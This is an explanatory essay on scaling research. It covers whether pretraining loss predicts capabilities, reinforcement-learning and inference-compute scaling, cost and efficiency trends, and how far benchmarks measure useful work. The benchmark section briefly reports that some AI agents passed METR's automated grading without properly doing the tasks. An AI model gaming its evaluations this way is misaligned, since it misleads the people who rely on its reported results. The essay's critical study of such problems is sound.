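Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*. This held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Such a relation can hold even when nobody can forecast the task score at a given loss. A developer who reaches the same loss for less money would then get the same abilities.

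In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues relied on this relation and checked it in one case. They compared two positions for a network's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through it within a stable range, using models with 4 million to 134 million parameters. Both designs followed a common trend when scores on several simple tasks, such as ARC-Easy, were plotted against loss. The check doesn't cover harder skills, because they had to choose tasks on which such small models do better than chance. They also warn that changing the data breaks the relation, and limit their method to research that improves the model without changing its data.

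Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, ran a broader test, asking what a developer can do after running out of new text. They compared training once on fresh text, training on the same text for many passes, and adding paraphrases. A small language model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in styles such as questions and answers or tables. The researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from a single collection, Dolma-3.

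Repeated and paraphrased tokens are worth less than fresh ones, so Qin and colleagues changed the data term in DeepMind's formula from B/D^β to

B / (D + η × D′)^β,

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, a different quantity from Gadre's exponent, is the value of each as a fraction of a fresh token. This fraction shrinks as a developer adds more of them, and it shrinks faster for larger models.

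At a given loss, models that reread their training text and models that trained on paraphrases of it had about the same average accuracy on five tasks. This extends the relation between loss and accuracy a little, because the paraphrases changed the wording of the training data but kept most of the content.

Qin and colleagues go too far in calling loss a "sufficient statistic" for capability regardless of training settings. Their main evidence is an average over tasks, which hides differences between tasks. Their models scored close to chance in mathematics and programming, so for those tasks they measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy, which only shows that one loss predicts another. All of their text also came from one source, so they did not test the effect of changing the source, which should matter most.

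Much research on small models now relies on loss to predict task performance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose as the model memorised its training text. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. They judged their methods mainly by loss because task scores are noisy at this size. Whether such an improvement would help a larger model with real tasks depends on whether loss still predicts task performance when both the training method and the model size change.

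Forecasting loss, the first step, also takes more care than is often assumed. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of training settings for models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could not find a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune, so poor tuning can make a regular relation look irregular. Even after thorough tuning, separate estimates of the same law agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the floor on the loss differed.

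### Weight decay: a higher loss and better results after fine-tuning

Loss can also fail to predict task performance when the data stay the same. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed only the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages the model from relying on large values. The usual setting is 0.1. With a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) of 0.001, this shrinks each parameter by 0.01 percent per step.

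The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters, using the designs of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, a family of openly published models. They then fine-tuned each model by training it further on examples of a particular task. Six of the tasks required step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average results on these six tasks.

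| Model design | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best for loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the setting with the lowest loss did not produce the best final model. The clearest example is the over-trained OLMo 2 model. Its loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0, but both of the models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The largest gap, almost 0.1, is bigger than the 0.056 that DeepMind's formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, although the losses are for different text.

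Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model's internal organisation simpler and therefore easier to adapt. They trained simple classifiers to predict the topic or mood of a text from a model's internal state, and the classifiers were more accurate for models with stronger weight decay. Those models also fitted their training text less closely. Either effect could help with fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show which caused the improvement.

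This result is compatible with the findings of Mayilvahanan's group if the relation between loss and scores applies to models right after pretraining. Two models can perform equally well at that stage and respond differently to further training. Loss measures what a model has learned about its training text, but a developer who plans to fine-tune the model also needs to know how easily it will learn from new data.

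Lower loss still tended to go with better results in these experiments. Each group contained at most ten models, so the exact strength of the relation is uncertain. The researchers also expect that a much lower loss could outweigh the benefit of adaptability in very large or heavily over-trained models, but they did not test such models.

### Deep and wide networks

Loss can also fail to predict task performance when models differ in architecture. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models at ByteDance, each trained on 250 billion tokens of the company's own data. One had 512 layers, and the other had 128 layers but was twice as wide. The wider model had the lower training loss, but the two had almost the same average score on 14 tests, 52.2 for the wider model and 52.3 for the deeper one.

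The wide and deep models did better on different kinds of test, which the average hides. The wide model did better on eight tests, including LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage, a task very close to what loss measures. The deep model did better on six, including school mathematics problems (38.1 against 35.3) and a set of Chinese exams (61.4 against 57.8). Extra layers give a model more steps to work on a problem before it produces a token, which could help with reasoning while making little difference to ordinary text.

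This is weaker evidence than the weight decay results. Chen and Wei compared one model of each shape, used a different learning rate for each, and reported the loss on training text instead of held-out text. Some of the differences are also tiny. The deep model's lead of 1.2 points on HumanEval, for example, is two of 164 programming problems. The comparison does show that models with different losses can have equal average scores, but it would take repeated runs to establish that depth itself improves reasoning at a given loss.

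### Brain recordings

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a similar split outside language models, in ten models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers pretrained the models to fill in hidden parts of a recording, then tested them on 23 tasks, such as identifying sleep stages and imagined movements. They report that task performance can decline during a single training run while pretraining loss is still falling.

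One model with 46 million parameters reached an average accuracy of 59.05 percent after 29 passes through its data. The last version that the researchers tested, from a run of 50 passes, scored 57.07 percent. They picked the earlier version for its top score, which somewhat exaggerates the gap, but that version also did better on a second measure that they had not used to choose it.

For the first measure, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. For the second, they trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output. The two measures ranked the models differently in about a quarter of the 325 possible pairs of 26 models, so no single loss figure could predict both rankings.

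The result is only weak evidence about language models, because EEG recordings are noisier and scarcer than text, and predicting text may be closer to answering questions than filling in a hidden signal is to identifying a sleep stage. It does show that lower loss does not guarantee better task performance, even when the model, data and training method stay the same.

### Scores before and after post-training

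After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it further with examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning before people use it. This post-training can raise task scores a great deal, but the model's pretraining loss is already fixed by then.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related pretraining compute directly to the scores developers can attain with it, without using loss. They collected results for about 5,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained models exceed.

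This upper limit rose steadily with compute, along an S-shaped curve. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54 percent on difficult mathematics problems. The scores of models without post-training were much less regular, and a model with more compute often scored lower than one with less.

The contrast is partly statistical, because many developers may post-train the same base model, and the best of many attempts varies less than a single attempt. Including compute also improved the forecasts less than the smooth curves suggest. The researchers fitted their limits to one period and checked what share of the next period's models stayed below them. That share differed from the expected share by an average of 2.2 percentage points when the limits varied with compute, and by 3.6 points when a single limit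 applied to models of every size.

The effect of post-training depended on the task. Models without post-training were already close to the upper limit on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. The limit stayed about the same from one period to the next for four of the six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro.

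A curve fitted to the early models would have badly underestimated later mathematics scores. Zhang's group did not measure loss, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from post-training and how much from better pretraining data. Either could raise scores without a matching fall in loss. A developer who uses loss to predict final performance can therefore underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

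### When the link holds, and who could see it fail

The evidence supports using loss to compare models trained on the same data, provided that their loss is measured on the same text and they are scored without further training. Loss predicts average performance over many tasks more reliably than performance on one task, and it is more reliable for tasks on which small models already do better than chance. Repeating or paraphrasing the training text seems to weaken the relation only slightly. A new mixture of training data can make loss a poor guide to task performance, and fine-tuning can change which of two models is better even when they were trained on identical data. Almost all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far these conditions apply to the largest models.

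Developers often change several of these things at once between model generations. They can correct for this by training a new series of small models with each new recipe, as Gadre's group did for each of its three collections of text. But the correction takes more compute for task scores than for loss, and it doesn't cover post-training unless they post-train the small models too.

If loss stopped predicting task performance, people outside the companies that develop leading language models would have difficulty noticing. In 2004 anyone could see that transistor density and clock speed no longer rose together, because Intel published its chips' transistor counts, areas and clock speeds. Developers of leading language models publish many benchmark scores but few losses. Even a published loss would be hard to compare with another company's, because it depends on the test text and on how the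 tokenizer divides it. Outside researchers can study the relation in open models whose developers release checkpoints from many points in training, but those models are usually much smaller.

A disappointing benchmark score could mean that loss fell less than the developer expected, or that loss fell as expected but the score did not improve as expected. Telling these apart requires a forecast and a result for both loss and the score. OpenAI had these for GPT-4 and published part of the comparison in 2023.

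## The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next language models. Outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong because they did not have the loss figures. About a month later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor considered in *Is AI progress slowing down?* why companies might have trained larger models without releasing them. The training runs might have failed for technical reasons, the models might have been only slightly better than GPT-4, or developers might still have been trying to improve them by fine-tuning.

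Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that Sutskever had reason to promote scaling when OpenAI was raising money, but now ran a start-up that could afford far fewer chips. They thought it was too early to conclude that model scaling was over without evidence that developers had tried many new ideas, such as training on video, and failed.

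OpenAI already had another way to use computation. In September 2024 it had announced o1, a model it trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. This made it worthwhile to use more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while working on a task.

Reinforcement learning started from a small base and grew quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*

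Chipmakers had made a similar change in 2004, when they kept total throughput rising by adding cores instead of speeding up the clock. Extra cores helped only programs that could divide their work, and reasoning also helped some tasks more than others. Narayanan and colleagues found that o1 improved greatly on earlier models in mathematics and physics exams, less in biology, and hardly at all in English.

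Some of these gaps were easier to close than those in old software. On a test of agents that reproduce the code behind research papers, the smaller reasoning model o1-mini scored 24 percent, while an ordinary language model scored 38 percent. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that developers had not yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools such as a web browser. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to agents too.

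### What the trend line could have told forecasters

In June 2024, five months before the reports, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict only loss, and that no similar regularity guarantees new abilities. They thought companies had already used most of the readily available text, and that customers wanted cheaper models more than bigger ones. They wrote that scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over. They also argued that the past course of a trend can't be used to predict when it will flatten, and gave processor clock speed as one example.

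In their account, chipmakers found further increases in clock speed too costly and mostly pointless, because the processor no longer limited a computer's overall performance. Intel's last increases in clock speed did take a lot of extra power, which supports the first point. But Intel acted as if faster clocks were still useful. It spent months trying to bring out a 4-gigahertz chip, and later kept its cores powerful partly because powerful cores ran existing programs faster. Programs that could not use several cores improved much more slowly after the change.

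Clock speed growth slowed sharply before it stopped, which was itself a warning sign. Power density and leakage, which engineers had been measuring for years, gave a clearer warning that anyone looking only at clock speed would have missed.

Adding compute was clearly still improving models. Over the training of o1 and then o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, from about 26 to 88 percent. Models have kept improving quickly through 2026. The suggestion that scaling was already finished holds up better for pretraining alone. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* also describes pretraining as having stalled, but developers publish too little about their pretraining runs for outsiders to check.

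### How reinforcement learning compute scales

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). The training algorithm then compares each mark with the group's average:

advantage = (mark − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer gets the same mark, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This helps explain why progress is often slow while the model rarely succeeds, then faster, then slow again once it solves most of the problems it can.

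Khatri and colleagues described this pattern with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for their best recipe, so the model has made 80 percent of its gain at twice Cmid and 94 percent at four times Cmid.

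The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The ceiling for this training recipe was a pass rate of 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02 based on repeated runs.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one experiment, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared recipes only by their early results could choose one that performs worse in longer runs.

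The forecast used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. When Khatri's group trained the model on small batches of problems, the model's pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising while its scores on other benchmarks stagnated. A developer who tracked only the held-out problems would have missed the stagnation.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute, with no ceiling above zero errors. The exponent k, which measures how efficiently a model learns, depended on the number of parameters, N:

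k = Kmax / (1 + N₀ / N).

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, Kmax, and one three times as large learns at three-quarters of it. In the experiments, the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics hardly improved programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no clear harm, but after 100 repeats the models overfitted.

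A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. By step 350, a model trained only on mathematics had stayed closer to the line, while one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore can't show whether the ceiling is near. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

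The choice of score also affects whether performance scales predictably. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small networks to play two computer games. Average game scores did not rise smoothly enough to forecast, so the researchers compared every pair of networks on the same levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. These rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network with ten times the compute of another would win nearly 80 percent of their comparisons. However, in one game the best network size sometimes shrank as compute grew, and the researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement learning task.

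| Study | What it trained | Shape of the curve | Test beyond the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model and a larger one | S-curve with a ceiling | 2 to 3 times the compute |
| Tan and colleagues | Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Power law in the error rate | From 32 to 72 billion parameters |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter model | S-curve or straight line | Almost 2 times the compute |
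| Zheng and colleagues | Small game-playing networks | Straight line in Elo rating | 10 to 100 times the compute |

Forecasts of how language models' performance grows with compute extend over a much smaller range than OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4, which covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

### Whether pretraining loss still predicts the final model

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, so its results depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning.

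Pretraining loss predicted the final success rate very well. The rank correlation between them was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the largest, ignoring the sign. Loss was a poorer guide to how well the models did before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen's group combined these results in a formula,

success rate = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref),

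where L is pretraining loss, C is reinforcement learning compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts loss into a success rate at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, which depends on the model's size and pretraining data. According to the formula, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for one with 680 million.

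The same pattern appeared in mathematics when the researchers started reinforcement learning from 14 different points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter language model. Pretraining loss and final performance stayed linked in these experiments, although many people had expected them to decouple. But Shen's group compared models trained on the same kind of data, which is also when loss best predicts scores before post-training.

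Loss can mislead when a model has to learn several skills. Suppose 95 percent of the training text is easy problems and 5 percent is hard ones, and two models are compared by the probability they give to the right answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hard problems | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Chance of solving a hard problem in 16 attempts | 0.2% | 56% |

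Model A has the lower loss, but reinforcement learning that started from it would almost never find a right answer to reward on hard problems. Training that started from Model B would find one for more than half of them. Researchers call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports a real case in which loss kept falling in the second half of training while coverage of a less common type of problem got worse.

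*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes further evidence that coverage affects what post-training can achieve, and that changing the pretraining data changes which behaviour reinforcement learning strengthens. A developer can estimate coverage by drawing many answers to each problem and counting the problems the model solves at least once. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) cites a finding that this count, taken after fine-tuning, predicts the result of reinforcement learning better than the model's ordinary score does.

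Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues often found that, after training, the success rate on a single attempt rose but the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. After training, 12.7 percent of the model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. But 16 attempts can miss a method that a model uses only occasionally, so some of these methods may not have been new.

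### How inference compute scales

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of problems a model solved at least once often grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software faults, one model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent at least once in 250 attempts.

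When a model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or a test still has to pick out a correct one. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If 5 percent of the model's attempts are right, about 84 percent of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1 percent of attempts are right, about 9 percent of the accepted answers are, so most of the additional answers that pass the test are wrong. Narayanan and colleagues report that in many realistic programming tasks with a slightly imperfect test, performance peaked and began to fall after about ten attempts.

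A model can also reason for longer in a single attempt. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off. It levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations per question on easier mathematics tests, and at much higher compute on harder ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandoned a correct answer when they reasoned for longer.

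Harder problems need more reasoning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the length of correct solutions grew as a power law in the size of the problem. Users pay for this extra length with every question, whereas training is a one-time cost for the developer.

### Ord's argument about cost

Even if performance keeps rising predictably with compute, progress may become too expensive. Ord's essay on the scaling paradox, published by Forethought in January 2025, begins with OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on AIME. The scores rose in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the previous model. Computer scientists usually consider a method to scale badly if it needs exponentially more resources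 for steady gains.

Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Ord replied that this reduces the compute needed for every step of improvement but doesn't change how many times more compute each step needs than the one before.

In October 2025, Ord applied the argument to reinforcement learning and inference compute. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times the inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement learning trend is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this estimate, 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute improves the score about as much as 100 times the inference compute.

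Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because companies used so little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total training cost by only about 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more inexpensive tenfold increase after GPT-5.

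Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the charts contained few points, and better training methods can make the line steeper. In experiments by Khatri's group, their recipe improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

The exchange rate also can't apply to every model. A model without reasoning training often can't make good use of 100 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference compute could solve before. Ord's estimate is therefore reasonable for o1 and o3 on a mathematics contest, but it is weak evidence about where progress will stop.

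Another reply is that better models may be worth exponentially more, a possibility Ord himself allowed for in 2025. A contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task which takes a person twice as long is worth only twice as much and so justifies at most twice the compute. An agent that finishes a whole project may well be worth more than one that does the same work in pieces, because nobody has to divide up the project and check each part.

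### Price per token and cost per task

A falling price per token does not guarantee cheaper work. If someone can recognise failures at no cost and try again, then on average

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate.

A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses 30 times as many tokens is three times as expensive if it succeeds equally often.

The price per token can rise while the cost of reaching a given result falls. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3, so each token was nearly three times as expensive.

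Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so the extra cost of reasoning is temporary for any one task. However, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, where the savings may therefore be smaller.

The most capable models could still become more expensive to use, because people give them longer tasks. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts by the evaluation group METR show the length of task an agent can complete, but not the cost of completing it. If both triple every year, agents keep costing the same fraction of a human's wage, but if cost grows faster than task length, they become less competitive. Ord found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work was rising exponentially.

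A later analysis reached the opposite conclusion. It found that, for tasks at the length where each new leading model succeeds half the time, the cost of using the model had not risen relative to the cost of paying a person. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, that length still doubled about every three months. This is good evidence against recent gains having come mainly from spending more on each task, at least for the kinds of task METR uses. However, the analysis compared longer and shorter tasks using only successful attempts, which leaves out what a buyer pays for failed ones.

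### How fast efficiency has to improve

If each step takes many times more compute, progress at a steady budget requires compute to become cheaper at a steady rate. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, put this into a formula for loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value:

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ × ln 2))^(−κ).

Here γ is the number of times efficiency doubles each year, including gains from better chips, software and algorithms. The exponent κ measures how quickly loss falls with compute, and Lu used 0.048, close to the value Kaplan's group found. The formula assumes constant power use and starts from one year of computing at the original efficiency. The table applies it to a 32 percent reduction in loss, which takes about 3,000 times the original compute.

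| Efficiency doublings per year | Years to reduce loss by 32 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,100 |
| 0.5 (Moore's law) | 20 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

The years are only illustrative, because the formula has no floor on loss. In Lu's example, loss falls from 1.0 to 0.68, but DeepMind estimated that even an ideal predictor would have a loss of 1.69 on its text. Companies have also increased their power use instead of holding it constant.

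Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, adds a floor and separates the calculations that a model requires from the energy they take:

energy = calculations / efficiency.

A scaling law sets how much computation a result takes, while engineers can keep making that computation more efficient. Lu compares this with Moore's law, which worked more as a shared expectation that guided the chip industry's investment than as a law of nature. AI has no single agreed rate of efficiency improvement. By one estimate, the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months, or 0.75 doublings of efficiency a year. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, which is about four doublings a year. But that second figure is for matching an old model, so it is weak evidence about the cost of building a better one.

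Leading AI supercomputers improved their performance per watt by 34 percent a year, or 0.42 doublings, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, or 1.6 doublings. Together, these earlier figures give a combined rate of roughly two doublings a year, four times the rate of Moore's law, with most of the gain coming from algorithms. The hardware gains may also end sooner. After the H100 of 2022, chips had fewer than three doublings left before the estimated energy limit of current transistors. At 0.42 doublings a year, they would reach it by about 2029, unless they use shorter numbers or a different kind of transistor.

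## Benchmark scores and useful work, 2025 to 2026

AI developers report progress mainly through benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. A benchmark score is a proxy for useful work, much as clock speed was a proxy for performance when Intel advertised its chips by the gigahertz. In 2004 anyone could compare performance directly by timing the same program on an Intel chip and on an AMD chip with a lower clock speed. Checking an AI agent's work is harder, and can take a person nearly as long as doing the work.

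### How scores can rise faster than usefulness

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, so developers train models most heavily on tasks that a program can score. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks because they need scores too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

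Scores can also rise because answers leak into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's questions, but the answers to a fifth of them were in its training data. If it gets all of those right, it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100, or 68 percent, without being any more capable. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests for AI, therefore reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps hidden, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, but this doesn't stop developers from practising on similar tasks.

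Agents sometimes pass automated grading without doing the task properly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR, an evaluation group, reviewed successful runs on its longest software tasks and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate.

The same model can also get very different benchmark scores depending on its harness. The harness is the software around the model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

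### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup. The table also includes two earlier models.

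| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Switching harnesses improved the score more than raising the reasoning setting did. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness and 96.7 percent in the adapted one. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness.

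In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on an earlier model. The Claude Opus 5 result comes from a different harness, which Strands Agents built and describes in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI's two features are general and not specific to these games. A customer who uses them may get performance closer to the adapted score, so the standard score can understate how useful a model is. But only a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies. Someone who compared GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent with Fable 5.2's 79 percent would put Astra ahead, although Fable leads by almost 9 points in the standard harness.

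The improvement is large in both setups. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the adapted setup. But ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. An office worker often has to decide what the goal should be, and may not find out for months whether the decision was right.

### METR's time horizon

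METR's best-known measure comes closer to ordinary work. Its staff give AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the results for each model. The method amounts to fitting the curve

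success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was only about 1.5 hours. These values imply an s of about 2/3. The curve then gives a success rate of 95 percent on ten-minute tasks and 31 percent on tasks that take a 40-hour week. It reaches 99 percent only for tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. A company that gave 12-hour jobs to a model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore still need to check the results.

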